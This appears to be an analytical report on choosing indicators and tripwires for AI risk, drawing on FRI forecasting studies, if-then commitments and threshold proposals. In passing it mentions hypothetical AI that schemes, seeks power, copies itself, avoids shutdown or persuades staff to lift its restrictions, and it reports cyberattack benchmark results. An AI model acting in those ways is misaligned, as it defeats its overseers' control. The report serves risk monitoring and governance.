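VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U)).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new belief is from an old one. For a new probability *q* and an old probability *p*,

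KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the extra logarithmic penalty a forecaster should expect for keeping *p* when the right probability is *q*. The value of information is the average of that penalty over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. It equals the improvement the forecaster expects in their score on U from learning the answer.

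Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 20% chance, and puts the risk of U at 4% if the event happens and 0.25% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%. Moving from 1% to 4% gives a divergence of 0.0259, and moving from 1% to 0.25% gives 0.0041. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.0259 + 0.8 × 0.0041, or about 0.0084.

That number means little until it is compared with the largest possible value, which is the value of learning whether U will happen. For a forecaster who starts at 1%, that maximum is 0.0560. The question's value is 0.0084, so it resolves about 15% of the forecaster's uncertainty. This share also allows a fair comparison between a forecaster who starts at 0.1% and one who starts at 20%, who has far more uncertainty to resolve.

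The next table compares this question with two others for a forecaster who also starts at 1%.

| Invented question | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 4% | 0.25% | 15% |
| A shocking but very unlikely event | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 3% |
| A likely event with a weak connection to U | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

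The shocking event would multiply the risk by 50, but the forecaster is nearly sure it won't happen and so expects to learn little by watching for it.

The risk if the event doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers, so the researchers didn't ask for it. Those three have to be consistent. A forecaster who gives U a 1% chance and the event a 20% chance can't put the risk given the event above 5%, because 20% of anything higher would exceed 1%. Many respondents gave inconsistent answers at first, and the survey prompted them to revise.

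### What the 2024 study found

The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to rate carefully, so eight superforecasters first gave snap judgements, at about a minute per question. The researchers used these and other criteria to draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes each on 13 of the 75, and rated ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold for comparison. Eleven experts worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six rating each.

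For questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored 0.00%.

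McCaslin and colleagues point out that the platforms weren't trying to find questions that shed light on extinction. It would have been surprising if they had done as well. Although the questions from the interviews were nine times as informative, those that resolve by 2030 resolved an average of only 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

The table gives the average share of uncertainty resolved by the questions that one group or the other rated highly.

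| Event | By | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response fails to reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their money, elections or other parts of life | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning (the basis of today's AI) doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
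| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction will be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned with its makers' aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
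| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| AI does much of large companies' buying by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Both groups ranked the question about AI locking people out first among those for 2030. But most of its score came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum, while the average score for the other seven was about 0.5%. The question about a million deaths, which ranked first overall, also did so because of one person.

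The ratings weren't stable either. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' snap judgements of value barely correlated with their later, more careful ones. All of them implicitly rated the revenue question as worthless in the first round, but it came second in the next. No difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant. The overall advantage over the popular questions looks more robust, since the ratio is still about six if the top 2030 question is scored using only the other seven superforecasters.

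The shortlist probably missed some good questions. The researchers relied on colleagues who knew the experts' views well to predict which questions the experts would find useful, and these colleagues predicted badly. The experts rated the question about AI doing companies' buying second among the 2030 questions, but it was on the list only because the researchers had picked it at random from the lower half to check the selection process.

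A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a different objection. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI locked people out than if it didn't, but the reader argued that such an incident might frighten governments into acting, which would make extinction less likely. Both could be true, because a conditional forecast also reflects what the event reveals about how dangerous AI is. The event is still worth watching for, because officials who see it will learn that the danger is greater than it seemed and that the public may now support action.

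### Why the two groups wanted different evidence

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts found some of these useful too, but they learned far more from questions about whether AI would be aligned. They also learned more than the superforecasters did from some questions about AI capabilities.

The superforecasters' initial estimates of the risk of extinction averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 17%. People who already expect AI to become powerful enough to overthrow humanity mainly want to know whether humans will be able to control it. Those who doubt the whole argument learn little from news about one of its later steps. They want to see AI actually hurt people, or at least to see that the means of killing everyone exist. Many sceptics in FRI's other study thought that killing every human would be very hard, which probably explains why the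 pathogen question mattered to the superforecasters. That question nearly doubled their estimates on average, but slightly lowered the experts'.

The groups could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Assuming there is no capable and aligned AI by 2070, the experts' estimates rise by half on average, presumably because they imagine capable AI that nobody has managed to align. The superforecasters' estimates fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that there would be no capable AI at all. An indicator like this can't serve as a shared warning unless its definition separates the two cases.

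All the experts in the study were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so nobody can tell whether the two groups preferred different evidence because of their training or because of their views on the risk. A group of sceptical AI researchers might have asked for the same evidence as the superforecasters.

### What would bring sceptics and worried experts closer together

In April and May 2023, FRI had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, work with 11 worried experts for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Such catastrophes included extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting a million years.

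The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

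An answer can teach two people a great deal and leave them as far apart as before. The researchers therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much closer together two people can expect to be once they know the answer:

VOD = D − [*w* × D(c) + (1 − *w*) × D(not c)].

D is the pair's current disagreement about U, measured by how much each would improve their expected logarithmic score by adopting the other's view if the other were right. D(c) and D(not c) are their disagreements after they learn that the event did or didn't happen. They may also disagree about the chance of the event, so *w* is a compromise between their probabilities. A positive result means they expect to move closer together, and a negative one means they expect to move apart.

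Two people might put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40% only because they disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. If both think catastrophe is very likely with such growth and very unlikely without it, that question is a nearly perfect crux, because the answer will settle almost their whole disagreement.

The participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, but found nothing nearly so good. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers ranked all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried expert by how much this question would reduce their disagreement. The pair in the middle gave these answers:

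| | Sceptic | Worried expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is about 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or roughly 21.7 points, which is one point less than the present gap. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic measure.

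Finding the abilities would widen the gap between this pair's estimates. They can expect the gap to narrow only because the evaluators will probably find nothing, which would make the expert less worried. The same was largely true of the two groups as a whole. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

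Some popular topics were much less informative. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk from whether the American economy grows by 4% a year, whether the US government requires tests before AI is deployed, or whether AI writes academic reviews and top-ten phone apps by itself. Many participants thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, and couldn't say whether it would be good or bad news.

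The question most likely to widen the disagreement between the sceptical and worried groups was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's estimate would stay the same either way. The median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6% if the researchers did this and rise to about 32% if they didn't. Both groups thought the researchers probably wouldn't.

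Among the questions resolving by 2030, that one was also the most informative for the worried group. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. People evidently expect that whatever persuades colleagues they trust will persuade them too. A change in colleagues' views makes a poor tripwire, because nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for others to do so first, and because it doesn't identify which event to look for.

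### Why the cruxes explained so little

Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics whose forecasts are consistent will therefore nearly always expect to remain sceptics.

The groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They differed far more about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. An indicator of progress by 2030 can't settle much of that disagreement when the median dates are four centuries apart.

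Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each event separately, so their results don't show how several surprises at once would affect the forecasts. The conditional-trees study gives some idea, because seven of its superforecasters considered every combination of outcomes for four top questions: AI locking people out, AI causing a million deaths, a power-seeking AI being shut down, and pathogens that could cause extinction. By then, their average estimate of the probability of extinction had risen to 0.94% because two of them had become more worried. That estimate would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

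A weak crux can still make a good tripwire, because people can promise to act on an event without agreeing about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for events that would greatly raise people's estimates of the risk, however unlikely the events are. One red flag is a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so it has little value of information for them, but it would raise their median estimate of the risk to 1.3%.

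### Canaries and precursors

Both FRI studies looked for indicators by asking people what would change their minds. Another way is to work out what has to happen before a dangerous capability can exist. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed doing this with "canaries", named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. Experts list the milestones they think lie on the way to some transformative form of AI, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help to bring about. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the best candidates for canaries, because reaching one would allow progress in several areas at once.

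Experts may find it easier to draw an arrow than to estimate the chance of extinction given some event in 2050. The map also shows why a milestone matters, which a conditional tree doesn't have to do. McCaslin and colleagues allowed any informative event, whether or not it would cause anything. But arrows don't show how likely a milestone is or how much it would change anyone's estimate, so a milestone that everyone expects next year might have a dozen arrows and almost no value of information.

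Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) applies a similar idea to developers' safety policies. A precursory capability is a skill an AI needs before it can do something more dangerous. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, places these skills on a scale that ends at a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Its example is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. Apollo wants developers to report each precursor to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find it, before they deploy the model. The institutes would guard this information more closely as the skills approached the red line. Apollo also wants developers to use precursors as tripwires, because it considers the thresholds in existing policies too few and too vague.

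The value of a necessary skill as an indicator depends heavily on how close it is to the dangerous capability. Suppose a capability has a 10% chance of arriving by some date and requires an early skill that has an 80% chance of appearing by then. The chance of the capability rises only to 12.5% if the skill appears and drops to zero if it doesn't. Learning whether the skill appears resolves about 7% of the uncertainty about the capability, nearly all of it from the case where the skill is missing. If a later skill, also necessary, has only a 20% chance of appearing, its appearance raises the chance of the capability to 50%, and learning whether it appears resolves about 57% of the uncertainty.

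Early precursors are therefore more useful for reassurance than for warning. The reassurance depends on the precursor skill being necessary for the dangerous capability. An AI that can't do one step itself may be able to use a software tool or pay a person to do it, so evaluators should test whether the AI can work around that step.

### Informative, early, observable and hard to game

Indicators that carry a lot of information tend to come late. The experts' later questions reduced their uncertainty by an average of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030, a statistically significant difference despite the tiny sample. The superforecasters showed no clear difference between early and late questions, but their top choice was an event in which AI has already killed a million people, which would come too late to help prevent those deaths.

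Some of the most informative events are also hard to observe. AI companies' revenue is published, for example, but a company that shuts down a power-seeking model may not tell anyone. Question writers can replace a hidden event with a visible one, but the replacement may be less informative. Both groups in the sceptics' study cared about whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the result depended entirely on who was judging. The METR question addressed much the same worry and did far better, perhaps because it named specific abilities and an evaluator to judge them.

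An indicator that triggers burdensome restrictions also gives people a reason to avoid triggering it. If the tripwire is a developer shutting down a power-seeking AI, the developer can avoid the restrictions by leaving the AI running, which would be more dangerous. Whoever chooses the members of an expert panel can bias its judgment. Deaths and lost savings are harder to fake, although people can still dispute whether AI caused them, and these indicators trigger only after the harm has been done.

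An indicator can have a high value of information, as FRI measures it, without affecting any decision. FRI's measure counts only the change in belief, whereas economists use the term for how much the answer would improve someone's decisions. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. An event that raised this person's estimate from 1% to 25% would be extremely informative but wouldn't change the policy response, while one that raised it from 0.1% to 1% might.

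No single indicator is likely to be good in every respect, but a cheap one can show when a better one is worth funding. The virology test is quick to run, though developers can train models to do well on it. A laboratory trial is slower but harder to game. A developer could promise to fund a trial whenever a new model does much better on the virology test, and save its strictest measures for a model that helps novices succeed in the laboratory.

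## Setting a tripwire early enough to act

After choosing an indicator, people have to decide what level should trigger a response. If the level is too high, the danger arrives before the protections are in place. If it is too low, developers pay for protections that nobody needs yet and may stop taking the alarm seriously.

### A worked case

In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky works through one if-then commitment in detail. The danger is an AI that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The hypothetical user has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

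Under the "then" part, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these requirements shouldn't release the model or even keep a copy of it.

The 10% figure needs a comparison group. If novices with a search engine would succeed 9% of the time, an AI that raises their success rate to 11% crosses the line while adding little danger. Karnofsky's ideal experiment therefore includes people working without the AI. Since nobody can safely run that experiment, the primer describes several substitutes:

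- Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work. Active Site's trial was roughly of this kind.
- Novices attempt such tasks while exchanging messages with a human expert, who plays the part of a future AI. This doesn't measure any existing model, but it shows which steps advice helps with. If even an expert can't talk novices through the work, an AI that is only as good as the expert probably can't either.
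- The model answers questions taken from those conversations, such as what has gone wrong in a photographed experiment.
- The model answers general questions about biology and chemistry.

The first two take months and cost a lot, while the last can run automatically. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests designing the cheap tests around a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. Any model able to pass the limit eval should also be able to pass each cheap test, so failing a cheap test suggests that a model lacks the dangerous capability. If a model passes the limit eval, the developer has no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and should assume that it may have it.

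### Six candidate tripwires

The same paper proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. The capability should lead to harm by a plausible route and might arrive fairly soon. Its description should be specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval. The potential damage should be very high even after society reacts, with at least a small but real chance of exceeding $100 billion or a substantial chance of exceeding $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, for example, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. The protections should also be difficult to put in place, since developers can adopt cheap and quick ones straight away.

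Karnofsky offers six candidates:

| Capability | Possible damage | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by Covid-19 | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising several modest state weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | Possibly worse than a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt tasks that normally need top experts |
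| Raising a modest state hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Security experts attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Researchers see whether AI greatly increases the number they find |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Hard to quantify | Persuasion experts try to beat the best existing cost per changed vote |
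| Doing all the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Speculative, but extreme | AI attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky presents these as a sketch and thinks the case for the two cyber entries is probably weaker than for some of the others. Persuasion seems to fit the criteria worst, because its damage is hard to estimate and the best response might be to let everyone use the AI for persuasion. It is on the list partly as a warning of more extreme abilities, such as an AI talking a company's staff into removing its restrictions. Automated AI research can also serve as an early warning, because developers are especially keen to automate their own work, and AI will probably be able to do that before it can do research in robotics or surveillance. Karnofsky discloses in the paper that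 he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

All six candidates are capability thresholds. A threshold can also be set on the computing power used to train a model, or on an estimate of the risk the model creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three types and recommends a different use for each.

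| | Compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Most novices can complete a stand-in for weapon-making | The yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people rises by more than 1 in 10,000 |
| When the answer is available | Before training | After testing | After testing and estimating everything between the model and the harm |
| Main weakness | Only loosely related to danger | Leaves out attackers, access and defences | Depends on very uncertain estimates |
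| Recommended use | A first filter | The main trigger | Helping to set capability thresholds |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has since revoked it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither rule covers the computing power a model uses to answer questions after training. Developers can improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer or try many times. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way.

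*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques for improving a model's performance by using more computing power when running it stop helping beyond a certain point. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated cyberattack in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, without levelling off. Anyone setting a capability threshold therefore has to specify how much computing power testers may use, or a model could pass as safe because the testers stopped early.

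Training also becomes more efficient. If developers need half as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a fixed threshold will miss it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A model below the threshold may therefore be dangerous, but the threshold can still help a regulator decide which models to test first.

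Capability thresholds are closer to the danger, but companies tend to set them based on whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm is. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make the thresholds too strict if attackers can't get hold of the model or society has good defences. Companies also define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. According to Anterola and colleagues, the same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

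Risk thresholds address the harm directly, and other industries have long used them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But people disagree enormously about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite British rules on transporting dangerous substances, under which a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is acceptable, and Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels, under which a one-in-a-billion yearly chance is unacceptable.

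AI also lacks aviation's accident records. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm, with and without AI, by multiplying the number of attempted attacks a year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. For cyberattacks, they find that public access to a model able to carry out a whole attack could add far more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. Most of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and the researchers don't base their proposed cyber threshold on the result. They give no figure for biology, because sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to provide data on any of the three inputs.

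Conditional forecasts can link the two kinds of threshold. The forecasters in the second biology survey put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks and at 0.7% if 25% did. A regulator willing to accept 0.4 percentage points of extra risk could treat 25% as the dangerous level and set the tripwire somewhere below it. But the forecasters disagreed so widely about the overall risk that the 25% figure is very rough. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

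Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. One suggested remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the total. This makes manipulation harder, but multiplying many separate probabilities can introduce errors.

### When an alarm justifies acting

A tripwire is like a smoke alarm, which sometimes goes off when there is no fire and sometimes stays silent when there is one. Let p be the probability that the danger is near, C the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. C covers things like delaying a release for nothing. M is how much worse things turn out if the danger is near and the developer doesn't act. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is worthwhile when the second is larger, which works out as

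p > C / (C + M).

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is close to a dangerous capability, and that the alarm sounds for 80% of models that are close and 10% of those that aren't. Out of 1,000 such models, the alarm sounds for 40 of the 50 that are close and 95 of the 950 that aren't. So 40 of the 135 alarms are real, and an alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 30%. The alarm stays silent for the other 865 models, 10 of which are close, so silence lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

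| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above | If silent (1.2%) | If it sounds (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| 3 times | 25% | Wait | Act |
| 10 times | 9% | Wait | Act |
| 50 times | 2% | Wait | Act |
| 100 times | 1% | Act | Act |

The alarm affects the decision only if a miss is between about 2.4 and 86 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, a 30% chance of danger isn't enough to justify acting. Above it, even a 1.2% chance is too high, so the developer should put the protections in place whatever the test result. The Carnegie Endowment primer similarly concedes that tests will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that people who think the risk is huge and imminent are unlikely to find if-then commitments cautious enough.

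M also depends on what rivals do. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model without protections, holding back prevents less harm. The primer therefore allows early voluntary commitments to include an "escape clause" for when a developer outside the agreement is close to building something more capable. Koessler and colleagues warn that with this kind of reasoning, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

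C depends on the response. Running another test costs much less than delaying a release, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) recommends saving the most expensive safety tests for models that cross a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-led AI project should have to report capabilities well below the level that would make it pause.

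In the example, the alarm might trigger a second test that gives a positive result for 90% of models close to the danger and 5% of the others. If the second test is also positive, the probability rises from 30% to about 88%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if, say, the model had memorised the answers to both. A laboratory trial is therefore a better check on a written test than another written test.

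Developers must also choose which score sets off the alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but causes more false alarms. The next table compares three invented settings, again with a 5% chance that the danger is near. The last three columns give the average cost per model, as a multiple of C.

| Setting | Sounds if danger is near | Sounds otherwise | M = 2C | M = 10C | M = 50C |
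|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| High | 50% | 2% | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.27 |

The high setting causes the least harm overall if a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, the middle setting if it is ten times as harmful, and the low setting if it is 50 times as harmful. A company bears much of the harm from a false alarm through lost sales, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. A company left to itself will therefore probably choose too high a setting, which supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

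If developers keep testing new models, later tests can catch a danger that earlier ones missed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. If tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance that they still haven't detected the crossing when AI is d units past the threshold is e^(−kd). With k = 0.5, there is an 8% chance that tests miss the crossing all the way to 10. When they do detect it, the average delay is about 1.5 units. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts that delay to 0.5 units.

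Developers also need tests for dangers beyond the threshold. In the model, if sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built good tests for such severe dangers, the chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to about 40%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance can exceed 80%. A lower threshold gives the tests more opportunities to detect the crossing. These figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms, but Bova and colleagues warn that staff facing a deadline may dismiss a real alarm as false and then work to justify the dismissal.

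### How much warning a margin gives

Suppose an indicator grows exponentially, as METR's time horizon has. If the danger begins at level D and the tripwire is at level W, there are log₂(D/W) doublings between them. The lead time is

doublings × doubling time − testing delay.

Subtracting the time needed to respond gives the time to spare. The testing delay can be as long as the interval between tests, because a model may cross the tripwire just after a test.

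A tripwire at a quarter of the dangerous level is two doublings below it. If the indicator doubles every seven months, the pace METR first reported for time horizons, the tripwire gives 14 months of warning before any deductions. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it gives about seven months.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers, calls for full dangerous-capability tests at least every six months once a developer's models have passed certain thresholds that take less effort to check. Testing every six months would leave a lead time of eight months at the slower pace, but only a little over one month at the faster one. The lead time falls by 85% when the doubling time only roughly halves, because the testing interval stays the same. Testing monthly would raise the lead time at the faster pace to about six months. The template also requires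 new tests whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as the last one tested, which could shorten the delay between tests when progress is fast.

A developer can also use the formula to decide where the tripwire should be. If the testing delay is I and the response takes R, the tripwire must be no higher than

W = D × 2^(−(I + R) / doubling time).

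Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time human work, and developers test every three months. The highest safe tripwires are:

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88 hours | 50 hours |
| 6 months | 66 hours | 28 hours |
| 12 months | 36 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 months | 11 hours | 53 minutes |

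The bottom row is the most worrying because *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of over two hours, so AI passed the 53-minute mark more than a year ago. If the faster pace continues, anyone who still needs two years to prepare for a danger at 160 hours will not be ready in time.

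Because nobody knows the future doubling time, a developer who is very worried about a miss should plan for a short one. The doubling time may also shrink after AI crosses the tripwire, especially if AI is speeding up AI research. Four doublings take 14.4 months at a constant 3.6 months each, but only 10.6 months if the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

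The calculation needs an indicator with a meaningful scale. A time horizon of 40 hours is a quarter of 160 hours, but a model that scores 13% on a virology test isn't a quarter as dangerous as one that scores 52%. For a test like that, developers have to estimate from past results how long models take to get from one score to another.

### Jumps that skip the margin

Indicators rise in jumps because developers train and test separate models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model that arrives six months after its predecessor will have a time horizon about three times as long on average. If the tripwire is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, at least one model should then cross it before any model becomes dangerous. If the gap between models is nine months, the increase is more than fivefold, and the next model after one just below the tripwire can already be dangerous.

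Something similar happened on a test cited by Anterola and colleagues, in which an AI agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

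If regulators had set a tripwire at a 10% rate of full attacks and treated a 50% rate as dangerous, they would have had no useful warning, because the best result went from zero to above both levels in about two months.

The rate can jump like this because an attack fails if any step fails. Suppose every step has the same chance of success. If that chance rises from 90% to 95% to 98%, the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 19% to 52%. The average number of steps completed before the first failure rises more steadily, from about 9 to 15 to 23, so the average is a better early indicator. A tripwire at 16 steps would have gone off in February, two months before the first full attacks, and one at 11 steps would have gone off in November. But the average doesn't distinguish GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview, which completed three times as many attacks.

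Part of the jump may be due to chance. A model that really succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so zero out of ten is weak evidence that a model can't complete the attack.

Anterola and colleagues propose several cyber thresholds of increasing severity. A model crosses the lowest if its rate of full attacks is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance. To prevent one lucky run from crossing the threshold, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. However, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. Requiring the lower end to be above 1% would fix this, because a model would then need two successes in ten attempts.

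### When the danger comes before the alarm

A test can detect only a capability that already exists, so a tripwire set at the dangerous level goes off only after somebody has built the dangerous model.

This matters less for harms that require public access. A developer can test the finished model, find that it gives good weapons advice and keep it private until the safeguards work. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and an AI that automates research may cause harm inside the company. METR's template therefore sets a different deadline for each protection. Safeguards against weapons advice must be ready before public release, and safeguards for automated AI research must be ready before the developer uses the model internally. Security against theft must be ready before the developer builds a model that reaches the threshold, so testing the finished model would be too late.

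The template deals with this by requiring a forecast. Before training a more powerful model, the developer must argue in writing that it won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections, and an outside organisation must approve the argument. The developer must also stop further development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting a round of tests that its security is adequate. Requiring a forecast can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but only if the developer can predict roughly what the next model will be able to do. Someone extrapolating from the number of full cyberattacks completed by February 2026 would probably have predicted too few for April.

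Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The first is reached when an AI company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their AI is trained and tested, and to be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computing power. The threshold is a deadline for this work, so a tripwire for starting it would have to come earlier.

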